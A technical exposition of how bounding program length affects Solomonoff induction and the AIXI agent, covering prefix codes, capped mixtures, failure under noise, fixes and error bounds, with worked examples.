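# Length caps in universal induction and AIXI: what a bound on program length lets an agent learn

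## Universal prediction, the agent AIXI and the idea of a length cap

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting how a sequence of data will continue. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and predicts with the weighted average. AIXI is an agent that Marcus Hutter built on the same idea in 2000. It treats its surroundings as an unknown program and takes the actions with the highest average reward over all the programs that fit its history. Neither can run on a real computer, because both require running infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. A length cap is a simple way to reduce the number of programs. The designer picks a number of bits, l, and drops every program longer than that.

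Solomonoff induction and AIXI still serve as ideals. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that researchers regularly draw on the method in trying to explain modern deep learning, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence. Anyone building a working system from either has to set finite bounds, and program length is an obvious quantity to bound.

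### Programs, prefix codes and complexity

A program is a string of bits. A universal machine is a fixed computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers, and a program's length is meaningful only relative to such a machine. The complexity K of an object is the length of the shortest program that makes the chosen machine output it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it, while a typical run of coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, but that constant can matter a good deal if the cap on program length is small.

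The machine also needs a way to recognise where a program ends. The usual solution is a prefix-free code, a set of bit strings in which no string is the beginning of another. If 010 is a program, then 0101 is not. This makes programs slightly longer. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives an upper bound of n + 2 log n, plus a constant, on the complexity of a string of n bits. The 2 log n term is for the bits that encode the program's own length.

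Because no program is the beginning of another, programs can be given weights that behave like probabilities. Each program of ℓ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$, and these weights sum to at most one, a fact known as Kraft's inequality. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, by Calude, Dinneen and Shu, explains this through a random draw. Suppose each bit fed to the machine is decided by tossing a fair coin. The chance that the tosses begin with one particular program of ℓ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. No run of tosses can begin with two different programs, because one of them would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities cannot sum to more than one. Gregory Chaitin's lecture *Randomness in Arithmetic and The Decline and Fall of Reductionism* gives the extreme case. If the one-bit strings 0 and 1 are both programs, their weights already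 sum to one and there can be no other programs.

The same inequality limits how many programs a cap can admit. If l = 20, every program has a weight of at least $2^{-20}$, and the weights sum to at most one, so there are at most $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, programs. Without the prefix rule, all 2,097,150 strings of one to 20 bits could be programs, and their weights would sum to 20.

### The universal mixture

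Write U for the universal machine and x for the data so far. Solomonoff's universal mixture gives x the value

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where ℓ(p) is the length of program p. This is the probability that the machine's output starts with x when coin tosses supply the program. To predict the next bit, divide: the probability of a 1 after x is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added at the end.

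We can work through an update by hand on a toy machine with only four programs. The codes below are prefix-free, and their weights sum to one half. On a real universal machine, other programs would take up some of the rest. The last four columns give each program's share of the remaining weight after the data in the column heading.

| Code | Weight | Output | 0 | 01 | 0101 | 01011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
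| 00 | 1/4 | 01010101… | 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/5 | 0 |
| 010 | 1/8 | 00000000… | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0110 | 1/16 | 01000000… | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0111 | 1/16 | 01011111… | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1 |

After a single 0, all four programs remain, and the three that print a 1 next hold three quarters of the weight, so the mixture predicts a 1 with probability 3/4. The next bit is a 1, which eliminates the all-zeros program. After 0101, two programs remain. The shorter one prints a 0 next, so the mixture predicts a 0 with probability 4/5. If the next bit is a 1 instead, the shorter program is eliminated and the four-bit program 0111 has all the weight, so this is the predictor's only wrong guess on this sequence.

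Models that give probabilities fit into the same scheme. After each bit, the predictor multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that bit, then divides all the weights by their total so that they again sum to one. A deterministic program gives each bit probability one or zero, so a single wrong prediction reduces its weight to zero. Sterkenburg explains that the mixture over programs and the weighted average over a very broad class of probabilistic models define the same family of predictors.

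### Why nobody can compute the sum

Infinitely many programs contribute to M(x), and some programs run forever without printing another bit. Whether a program belongs in the sum depends on whether it will ever finish printing x, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can answer questions of this kind (the halting problem). One can still approximate M(x) by running all programs in turn, a few steps at a time, and adding a program's weight when its output reaches x. The estimate rises towards the true value and never falls, but one cannot tell how far it still has to go. A prediction is harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such estimates, so more computing can move it in the wrong direction before it finally settles.

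Any predictor that runs on an actual computer, with or without a length cap, fails to learn some sequence that a program can generate. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument, which comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit at each step and then writing down a bit to which it gave one half or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

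### From predicting to acting

An agent affects the data it receives. In Hutter's set-up, it interacts with an environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. The horizon is how far ahead the agent counts rewards, and in the simplest version it runs to a last cycle $m$. The horizon has to be long enough for the task. In Hutter's example of chess with a reward only for winning, an agent that maximised just the next reward would play very badly.

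If the agent knew the environment, choosing well would be a matter of calculation. AIXI does not know it and uses the universal mixture in its place. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines AIXI in one line as the optimal policy in the mixture environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule out:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

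The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all environment programs q that would return exactly this series of observations and rewards if the agent took these actions. Since the series includes the past, a program that contradicts the agent's actual history contributes nothing, which is how AIXI learns. The square bracket holds the total reward along that possible future. The alternating sums and maxima then work back from the last cycle to the present one, averaging over what the environment might do and taking the best action in each cycle.

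According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weights, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

AIXI is also harder to compute than the predictor. Hutter's 2012 article calls its actions limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but never signals that it has done so. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that this is false for the usual definition with an infinite horizon. Ties are part of the reason, because it is hard to establish that two actions are equally good, even though either would do. An agent can be limit-computable if it uses a different definition of value and takes any action within a small margin of the best.

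### Two different caps

A length cap l keeps only the terms with ℓ(p) ≤ l and does not change their weights. The result is the capped mixture. In the toy example, a cap of three bits would keep the programs 00 and 010, and after the sequence 01011 the predictor would have no program left.

A time cap, t, limits the number of computing steps a program may take per prediction, or per cycle for an agent. Hutter's 2003 chapter combines the two in a mixture over models of at most l bits that also finish within t steps. This agent is computable, and its cost per cycle is of the order of

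$$(|\mathcal{Y}|\cdot|\mathcal{X}|)^h \cdot 2^l \cdot t$$

where |𝒴| is the number of possible actions, |𝒳| the number of possible inputs (observation and reward together) and h the horizon. With two actions, two inputs, a horizon of ten cycles and l = 20, that is about a trillion times t. Hutter calls the agent practically useless, and his alternative, AIXItl, puts the caps on policies instead.

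A length cap makes the list of programs finite but doesn't show which of them halt, so the time cap matters too. Calude and colleagues examined all programs of up to 84 bits on one particular machine. They ran each for up to 100 instructions and found about 3.2 million that halted, only two of which were 20 bits or shorter. They then had to prove that the programs still running would never halt, and they describe the method as essentially non-scalable. Even knowing which short programs halt doesn't show how much weight the cap excludes, because many long programs can together have substantial weight. Calude and colleagues needed a separate bound for programs longer than 84 bits, and with it they could establish only the first 64 binary digits of the total weight of all halting programs.

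Very small programs can also run for a very long time. A Turing machine with five states and two symbols is a table of ten instructions. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the slowest of these machines to halt takes 47,176,870 steps. The proof required deciding whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. A sixth state adds only two instructions, but BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the six-state problem as unsolved. One six-state machine halts only after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑8 is a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below it.

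For one fixed cap and a plain sequence, a predictor would work if it had a built-in table of which programs get stuck, and where. Such a table must exist because the list of programs is finite, but no general procedure produces it from l. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) explains why. If a computable function of n bounded the running time of every halting program of up to n bits, then running each program for that long would solve the halting problem. So no formula for t in terms of l can guarantee that nothing is lost.

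Even the table may not be enough for an agent. An environment program can read the agent's actions as the code of another program, run that program, and return an observation only when it halts. If the cap is large enough to allow one such interpreter, an agent that computed the capped mixture exactly would solve the halting problem. A length cap alone therefore leaves AIXI uncomputable, except perhaps when the cap is very small.

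It helps to report the weight lost to a length budget separately from the weight lost to programs that never halt. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this for a small programming language. For some tests, it also lowers a program's weight according to its running time, which is a softer alternative to a fixed time cap.

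The designer of an agent with a length cap must first decide whether the cap applies to deterministic programs, probabilistic models or the agent's policies. A cap of l bits then affects what the agent is still certain to learn and which sequences or environments are out of its reach. Both also depend on the choice of universal machine, since a regularity that takes 15 bits to describe on one machine may take 150 on another. For an agent that acts, the cap also affects what it explores, and each bit added to l can double the computing time. Once more data or computing time becomes available, the designer must decide whether to keep the cap, remove it or raise it step by step.

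## What to cap: deterministic programs, probabilistic models or policies

With a cap of three bits, the toy predictor had no program left after 01011, because each of its programs stands for one fixed sequence. A designer could instead cap programs that compute probabilities, or leave the hypotheses about the world uncapped and cap the agent's policies. The same value of l then gives three different learners, which differ most when the data contain random noise.

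### Three places for the cap

The most direct choice is the capped mixture over deterministic programs:

$$M_l(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ starts with }x,\ \ell(p)\le l} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Dropping every environment program longer than l bits from the AIXI formula gives the same kind of learner, because each remaining program returns one fixed series of observations and rewards for a given series of actions.

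*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* lists all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a small machine. Given some pairs of inputs and outputs, it keeps only the programs that reproduce every pair exactly. By the last pair, the remaining programs all give the same answer to the next question in 93% of cases. In those cases, a corrupted answer would rule out every program. This does not happen in the benchmark because a program on the list generated the data.

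The second choice is to cap programs that compute a probability for every possible string. The mixture with both a length cap and a time cap in Hutter's 2003 chapter is of this kind:

$$\xi_{l,t}(x) = \sum_{\rho\,:\,\ell(\rho)\le l,\ t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(x)$$

Here ρ is a probability model, ρ(x) is the probability it gives to data that start with x, and t(ρ) is its computing time. For an agent, these probabilities also depend on the actions taken. A deterministic program is a special case that gives its own sequence probability one. Hutter considers the bounds reasonable for many prediction and classification problems, where the law behind the data is easy to compute. He is less confident about games against a strong opponent or physical systems such as the chemistry of biomolecules.

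The third choice puts the cap on policies. In the same chapter, Hutter scores a policy p in cycle k by

$$V(p) = \sum_{q\text{ consistent with the history}} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq}$$

where V^{pq} is the total reward from cycle k to the horizon if policy p interacts with environment program q. The policy may have at most l bits, but q can have any length. The sum still covers infinitely many environments, which is why AIXItl works with provable estimates of it.

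A length cap on policies can allow good behavior in environments that the same cap on environments would exclude. Suppose an agent watches a video feed full of incompressible detail and gets a reward whenever it presses one particular button. The environment has a very long description, but the best policy takes only a few bits. Conversely, an optimal policy for a known computable environment with a finite horizon need not be much longer than the environment's description, because it can consist of that description and a fixed planning routine. Such a policy may be extremely slow, though, so a time cap could exclude it.

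### Why programs and models agree without a cap

Without a length cap, mixtures over deterministic programs and mixtures over probability models define the same family of predictors. Researchers had long known that the two agree up to a constant factor, and Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* that the two families are identical.

Their proof uses a machine that reads its program bit by bit and prints as it goes. Any program that prints something has two parts. The first is a code I(i), which tells the universal machine to imitate some other machine T_i. The second is a string p, which T_i reads as its input. The two lengths add, so the weights multiply, and the mixture becomes

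$$M(x) = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\ \sum_{p\,:\,T_i(p)\text{ starts with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The inner sum is the probability that T_i prints x when coin tosses supply its input, so it is a probability model, and M is a weighted average of such models. (Strictly, these are semimeasures, whose probabilities may add up to less than one because some machines stop printing.) Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every universal mixture over models there is a universal machine whose programs produce it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) extends the result to mixtures of universal mixtures.

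For example, suppose a machine that copies its input to its output has an eight-bit code. A program that makes the universal machine print a particular series of n fair coin tosses can consist of this code followed by the tosses themselves, so it has length 8 + n and weight $2^{-8-n}$. A fair-coin model with an eight-bit description has weight $2^{-8}$ and gives the series probability $2^{-n}$, so it also contributes $2^{-8-n}$. The deterministic program is n bits longer than the model's description because it contains the outcomes of the tosses, which the model leaves random.

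Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, explains the agreement intuitively by noting that the probability models lie in the convex hull of the deterministic ones, meaning that each is a weighted average of fixed sequences. For a fair coin, that average needs all $2^n$ sequences of n tosses, however large n is.

A cap on deterministic programs limits ℓ(I(i)) + ℓ(p), so the random bits count toward it. With l = 20, the copying programs can reproduce only the first 12 tosses. A cap on models limits only ℓ(I(i)) and doesn't truncate the inner sums. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) also starts its deterministic version from a program of at most ℓ bits, but there ℓ may be arbitrarily large. Fixing the bound in advance breaks the equivalence.

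### How coin tosses eliminate every program

A short count shows how quickly a capped list of deterministic programs runs out. There are fewer than $2^{l+1}$ strings of at most l bits, and so fewer than $2^{l+1}$ programs. Each program prints a single sequence, which agrees with n fair coin tosses with a probability of at most $2^{-n}$. The chance that at least one program agrees with all the tosses cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities:

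$$P(\text{some program survives } n \text{ tosses}) < 2^{l+1}\cdot 2^{-n} = 2^{\,l+1-n}$$

For l = 20 and n = 40, the bound is $2^{-19}$, which is less than 2 in a million. A prefix-free code allows at most $2^l$ programs, which halves the bound. The bound is no use for the first 21 tosses, because it is at least 1, but it halves with each toss after that.

Once the data have ruled out every program, M_l(x) is zero and the prediction M_l(x1)/M_l(x) is 0/0, which is undefined. Sterkenburg mentions a milder form of this problem, in which a single predictor gives probability zero to what actually happened. That predictor can "go into a coma", a phrase he takes from Kelly, but the mixture keeps predicting without it. He says this is harmless as long as it does not happen to all the predictors. That condition holds for a mixture over all computable models but not for a capped list of deterministic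 programs.

The coin tosses need not come in a row. If every tenth bit is a toss and the other nine follow a simple rule, 40 tosses take 400 bits, and the same bound applies. Rarer noise takes longer to have this effect. Suppose each bit of a rule-following sequence has a 1% chance of being flipped. A prefix-free code allows at most 1,048,576 programs under a 20-bit cap, and at best these cover the most likely patterns of flips. For 1,000 bits, those are all the patterns with at most two flips and a small share of those with three. Since about ten flips are typical, the chance that any program fits all 1,000 bits is below 0.3%.

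The mixture over models does not have this problem. After 40 tosses, the eight-bit fair-coin model still contributes $2^{-8}\cdot 2^{-40}$ to the mixture, which is not zero, and it predicts the next toss with probability one half. Hutter points out in his 2003 chapter that in noisy worlds the complexity of the data grows in proportion to their amount, while the complexity of the law that produces them can stay small. A cap on model length limits only the complexity of the law.

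Capping the length of probabilistic models still doesn't guarantee that the predictor learns a noisy rule. If the rule takes 15 bits and describing the noise takes another 8, the full model is 23 bits long and exceeds a 20-bit cap. The predictor may then have no better model than the fair coin, even though the rule alone would fit.

### The same count for an agent

The argument carries over to an agent because, as Hutter notes in his 2003 chapter, a deterministic policy and a deterministic environment program together produce exactly one history. If the agent's policy is fixed, there are therefore at most as many possible histories as environment programs, which number fewer than $2^{l+1}$.

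Now let the real environment be noisy. Suppose that in every cycle, whatever has happened before and whatever the agent does, no single input has a probability above β. The chance that the real history matches one particular history for k cycles is at most $\beta^k$, so the chance that any environment program survives is below

$$2^{\,l+1}\cdot\beta^{k}$$

If each observation includes a fair coin flip, β is one half and the result is the same as for prediction. With β = 0.9 and l = 20, the bound falls below 2 in a million after 263 cycles, which is very little experience for an agent with a camera.

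This argument also applies to a learning agent, even though its behaviour changes. An agent that maximises expected reward and has a fixed rule for ties follows a deterministic policy, because the same history always leads to the same action. The argument covers random actions too, because the bound holds for each possible series of the agent's random choices. The agent could keep some programs from being ruled out only by staying in a part of the environment without noise.

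*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) studies an agent that depends on such a list. The agent has a finite class of deterministic environments and acts as if the most favourable one were true. When the history contradicts that environment, the agent picks another that is still consistent. If the true environment is in the class, the agent receives the maximum reward from some point on. In a noisy world, no deterministic environment is the true one, and the agent eventually has none left to pick.

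An agent's failure can be harder to notice than a predictor's. Hutter's 2003 chapter defines expected reward as a fraction whose denominator is the total weight of the consistent environments, then drops the denominator because it is the same for every policy and doesn't affect the choice. If no environment program remains consistent, the numerator is zero for every policy, so all actions tie. Hutter suggests breaking ties between policies by taking the first in a fixed order. An agent that applied this rule to its actions would repeat one action from then on without raising an error.

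### Repairs and warning signs

The simplest repair is a fallback prediction. The designer reserves a small share ε of the initial weight for a fair coin and uses

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,M_l(x) + \varepsilon\,2^{-n}$$

where n is the length of x. This is never zero. It also costs little while the programs are doing well. If even one program survives, M_l(x) is at least $2^{-20}$ under a 20-bit cap, so after 40 bits the coin has less than a millionth of the weight for any ε up to one half. After the last program fails, though, the prediction is one half for every later bit. In the sequence with nine regular bits for every coin toss, the predictor would get half of all bits wrong, when an error rate of 5% is possible.

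A better repair puts noise into the hypotheses. The forum post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* argues that induction with limited resources is useless if a hypothesis must reproduce a large body of data exactly. The post proposes to judge each hypothesis by the probability of the data after adding noise. In the simplest version, each bit that a program prints has a chance ε of being flipped. A program that was wrong e times in n bits then gives the data a probability of

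$$\varepsilon^{e}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-e}$$

so that each error reduces the program's weight without eliminating it. With ε = 0.1, a program with four errors in 40 bits gives the data about 2.5 million times the probability that a fair coin does.

Flipping a deterministic program's output bits can account for a faulty sensor but not for chance events that change what happens next. If a die decides where a piece moves on a board, a deterministic program that has the wrong roll will predict the wrong positions for the rest of the game. Flipping its output bits does not correct the position it is computing from. A probability model can include the die itself and continue from the position that the agent observes. For most real data, then, the cap should apply to probability models, and at least one model short enough to fit under it must never give any outcome probability zero.

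With a capped list of deterministic programs, one can monitor the total weight $M_l(x)$ of the programs that survive. While any program survives, $-\log_2 M_l(x)$ is at most l, because no surviving program has a weight below $2^{-l}$. On a sequence that one of the programs generates, this number rises and then levels off. On fair coin tosses, it rises by at least one bit per toss on average until it reaches the limit and the programs run out. A confident prediction may still be unfounded, because a predictor with one program left assigns probability one to that program's next bit, even if the actual next bit is a coin toss.

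A weight of zero can mean that the data are noisy, that they follow a rule too long for the cap, or that the right program exceeded its time limit. Raising l by ten bits helps distinguish noise from a long rule. If the data are fair coin tosses, all the programs are ruled out again about ten tosses later, but if they follow a long rule, a program keeps matching the data once the cap is large enough to include it.

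A mixture over models can also fail in this way for purely numerical reasons. Double-precision numbers cannot represent positive values much below $2^{-1074}$. A fair-coin model's weight halves at every toss, so it rounds to zero after a little over a thousand tosses. Storing the weights as logarithms, or rescaling them after each bit, prevents this.

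## What a capped predictor is guaranteed to learn

A capped mixture that never gives the data probability zero can always make a prediction, though possibly a poor one. The error that can build up depends on the source, the process that generates the data. If the source has a description of at most l bits, the total error has a fixed limit proportional to l, however long the data continue. If its description is longer, the limit depends on how well some short model approximates it. Both results are for a predictor, whose guesses do not change the data, whereas an agent also has to explore.

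### Deterministic sources within the cap

Write ν for a model in the capped mixture $\xi_l$ and ℓ(ν) for its length. For every string x,

$$\xi_l(x) \ge 2^{-\ell(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. This property is called dominance, and all the guarantees below follow from it.

Suppose that a program of ℓ bits prints the data, where ℓ ≤ l, and that the program also meets any time cap. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the mixture gives to the correct bit at step t. The product $p_1p_2\cdots p_n$ is the probability it gives to the first n bits together, and by dominance this never falls below $2^{-\ell}$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and $1-p$ is never more than $-\ln p$, so

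$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}(1-p_t)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{n}-\ln p_t\;\le\;\ell\ln 2$$

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) gives this proof for any countable class of models. Under a 20-bit cap, the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong bits add up to at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9, over an infinite sequence.

The toy machine with four programs shows how the predictor uses up this allowance. Its four-bit program 0111 prints 01011111…, and the mixture predicts the first five bits as follows.

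| Correct bit | Probability given to it | Error | $-\log_2$ of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 0.80 | 2.32 |
| Total | 1/8 (product) | 1.22 | 3.00 |

After this, only the correct program remains and the errors stop. The total of 1.22 is well below the limit of 4 ln 2, or 2.77. The last column measures the same thing in bits of code. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that one can encode an outcome of probability p in about log(1/p) bits. A capped predictor therefore never needs more than l bits to encode a sequence that one of its programs generates.

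### Counting mistakes

If the predictor must name the next bit instead of giving a probability, it can take a weighted vote and choose the bit predicted by the surviving programs with more total weight. Each wrong vote eliminates programs holding at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than one, so after m mistakes it is at most $2^{-m}$. The correct program, of length ℓ, keeps its weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so m cannot exceed ℓ. With a cap of l = 20, the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes, and at most five if the correct program has five bits.

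An unweighted vote, known as the halving algorithm, also makes at most 20 mistakes, because it starts with at most $2^{20}$ programs and each mistake removes at least half of them. However, it loses the better guarantee for short programs. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) credits the algorithm's use for mistake bounds to Nick Littlestone's 1988 work. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) lists as drawbacks that halving works only on finite classes and that its running time is at least proportional to the size of the class. A length cap makes the class finite, but the vote may still need to run a million programs to predict each bit.

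A better voting rule could not improve the limit much. In the earlier example of a machine with an eight-bit copying code, 20-bit programs can print every 12-bit string. For any deterministic predictor, one of these 4,096 strings makes all of its first 12 guesses wrong.

The limit says nothing about when the mistakes happen. A short program can print a million zeros before its first one, and the predictor will probably get that bit wrong. But one can calculate how many mistakes may still be to come, which is the subject of *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. For a capped list of deterministic programs, the halving argument can start from the present weight $M_l(x)$ in place of one. The number of future mistakes is then at most

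$$l+\log_2 M_l(x)$$

If the correct program is on the list and the surviving weight is $2^{-15}$ under a 20-bit cap, the predictor will make at most five more mistakes.

### Random sources within the cap

For a source μ that gives probabilities, the natural measure of error is the distance between the true and predicted probabilities. Let y be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the data so far, and z the mixture's prediction. The squared error, summed over both possible bits, is $2(y-z)^2$. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* details the three-step proof that the expected total of this error is at most ℓ ln 2.

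The first step is to define the cumulative divergence, which compares the probabilities that the source and the mixture give to the whole string:

$$D_n(\mu\|\xi_l)=\mathbf{E}\left[\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi_l(x_{1:n})}\right]$$

The expectation is over data from the source. Since both probabilities are products over the n bits, the logarithm splits into a sum, and $D_n$ is the expected total of the divergences at each step. Secondly, dominance limits the ratio inside the logarithm to $2^\ell$, so $D_n$ is at most ℓ ln 2. The third step is an inequality for a single prediction:

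$$2(y-z)^2\;\le\; y\ln\frac{y}{z}+(1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-z}$$

The right-hand side is the divergence at that step. Summing over all steps gives a total expected squared error of at most ℓ ln 2, which is again 13.9 for a 20-bit source. Some statements of this result have half that bound because they count the squared error for only one of the two possible bits. A prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is at most 693.

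With a random source, even someone who knows the exact probabilities makes mistakes. Let E be the expected number of mistakes made by always naming the truly likelier bit. Hutter proves that a predictor that names the bit the mixture considers likelier will make fewer than

$$D_n+\sqrt{4E\,D_n+D_n^2}$$

additional mistakes on average. Suppose a 20-bit source follows a rule but flips each bit with a 10% chance. In 10,000 bits, an informed predictor makes 1,000 mistakes on average and the capped predictor at most about 250 more. In a million bits, the figures are 100,000 and about 2,370, so the difference in error rates shrinks toward zero.

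The same paper applies this to a betting game. One die has four black sides and two white, another has four white and two black, and the dealer chooses between them by a fixed rule. The player stakes \$3 each round and receives \$5 for naming the right colour. A player who knew the rule and always named the more likely colour would gain 33 cents a round on average, while one who guessed colours at random with the true probabilities would lose 22 cents. A player who has to learn the rule from the mixture can expect to be ahead after about 330 × ℓ ln 2 rounds, which is roughly 4,600 for a 20-bit source. Learning takes this many rounds because the dice are noisy and the profit margin is small.

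### When only part of the data follows a short rule

The guarantee requires the whole source to fit under the cap, including the parts that nobody needs to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, use the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The classifier may be simple, but if the data alternate between a film and its label, the source must also generate the films, and a realistic model of films is not simple.

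Even the full universal mixture has weaker guarantees when only some bits are regular. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that its errors on the regular bits tend to zero, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov later proved that the sum of these errors can be infinite, even if the only rule is that every second bit repeats the one before it. For general patterns, their bounds on sums of higher powers of the errors are finite but grow exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. For classification, the bounds are polynomial if the classifier also runs within a fixed time limit.

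A designer can avoid the problem by using models that take the films as given and predict only the labels. Dominance then applies to the labels alone. If a k-bit program computes the labels from the films and k ≤ l, the errors on the labels sum to at most k ln 2, however complex the films are.

### Sources above the cap

Now let μ be a source with no description of at most l bits. The mixture does not contain μ, but we can compare each with any model ν that it does contain:

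$$\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\xi_l(x)}=\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}+\ln\frac{\nu(x)}{\xi_l(x)}$$

By dominance, the last term is at most ℓ(ν) ln 2. Taking the expectation and choosing the best ν gives

$$D_n(\mu\|\xi_l)\;\le\;\min_{\nu:\,\ell(\nu)\le l}\big[\,\ell(\nu)\ln 2+D_n(\mu\|\nu)\,\big]$$

Hutter uses the same decomposition to show that the universal mixture predicts well even for some sources that no program can compute. The total squared error is still at most $D_n$, so the capped predictor does about as well as the best short approximation to the source. The ν that gives the best bound can change with n. It may be a very short, crude model for the first hundred bits and a longer one for the first million.

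For example, take the 15-bit rule from the previous section, whose output has 1% of its bits flipped. An exact description of the noise needed 8 more bits, so it didn't fit under a 20-bit cap. Suppose a model with 10% noise needs only 5 more bits, so it does fit. Its divergence from the source is about 0.071 per bit. Over 10,000 bits, the bound is 727, compared with about 6,400 for a fair coin. The predictor never learns the correct noise rate, but the more likely bit under the model it relies on is correct 99% of the time, the highest rate possible.

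If the best model's divergence grows in proportion to n, as it does here, the total error can grow without limit. There are sources that no short predictor predicts well, and the bound is useless for them.

A low divergence does not always mean few mistakes. Suppose model A gives its favoured bit a probability of 99.9% and is wrong 10% of the time, while model B gives its favoured bit 80% and is wrong 15% of the time. The average of $-\ln p$ is 0.69 for A, because its rare mistakes add so much to the average, and 0.43 for B. The mixture will therefore shift its weight to B, which makes more mistakes. A less confident version of A would do better than both, but the mixture includes it only if its program fits within the cap.

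### A coin whose bias takes 1,000 bits to write down

A source can be easy to learn even if its shortest exact model is far longer than the cap. Suppose the cap is 100 bits and a coin comes up 1 with a fixed probability near 0.3, and that this probability has 1,000 binary digits with no pattern in them. An exact model of the coin takes at least about 1,000 bits.

One short model that can learn the coin is the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, which predicts from the frequencies so far. After n tosses, $n_1$ of which were 1, it gives the next 1 a probability of

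$$\frac{n_1+\tfrac12}{n+1}$$

After seven 1s in ten tosses, this is 7.5/11, or 0.68. The added halves keep the predicted probability from ever reaching 0 or 1. Hutter gives a general formula for the divergence a predictor accumulates while learning a continuous parameter. For this rule it comes to about $\tfrac12\log_2 n + 0.3$ bits, whatever the bias, which is 5.3 bits after a thousand tosses and 10.3 after a million.

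The extra loss is so small because $n$ tosses can determine the bias only to within about $1/\sqrt n$, which corresponds to its first $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ binary digits. The later digits have almost no effect on the data so far, so prediction does not require them.

Suppose the frequency rule takes 60 bits to write on the chosen machine. After a million tosses, the capped predictor's divergence is then at most 60 + 10.3 bits, or about 49 in natural units, and its average squared error per toss is below 0.00005. Raising the cap to admit the exact model would guarantee a total divergence of at most about 693 in the same units, however many tosses there are. The frequency rule's bound keeps growing with the number of tosses, but it stays below 693 until about $2^{1880}$ tosses.

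A fixed model with the bias rounded to 20 binary digits would also do well. Its divergence is at most about two trillionths per toss, so the total after a trillion tosses would be only about 2. Both models might be too long for a 20-bit cap. If the only model available is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.082 per toss and the predictor never improves.

Sources with more unknown numbers require more bits. If the coin's bias depends on the last three tosses, there are eight biases to learn, which takes about $4\log_2 n$ bits, or 80 bits for a million tosses. This is still very little compared with 8,000 digits.

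### Average and worst-case loss

So far we have compared predictors with the source, but we can also compare them with the uncapped mixture ξ. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) work out how much worse than ξ any approximation $\hat\xi$ does if its divergence from ξ is at most η bits. The expectation in this divergence is over data from ξ, so $\hat\xi$ needs at most η extra bits on average to encode such data. Li and Teng are interested in neural networks, which only approximate the ideal predictor for their training data.

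For a source drawn at random according to its prior weight, the expected excess squared error is at most η ln 2. In a single environment of complexity K, however, the excess can be of order $\eta\cdot 2^K$. Li and Teng prove that this bound is tight up to a constant factor for infinitely many environments.

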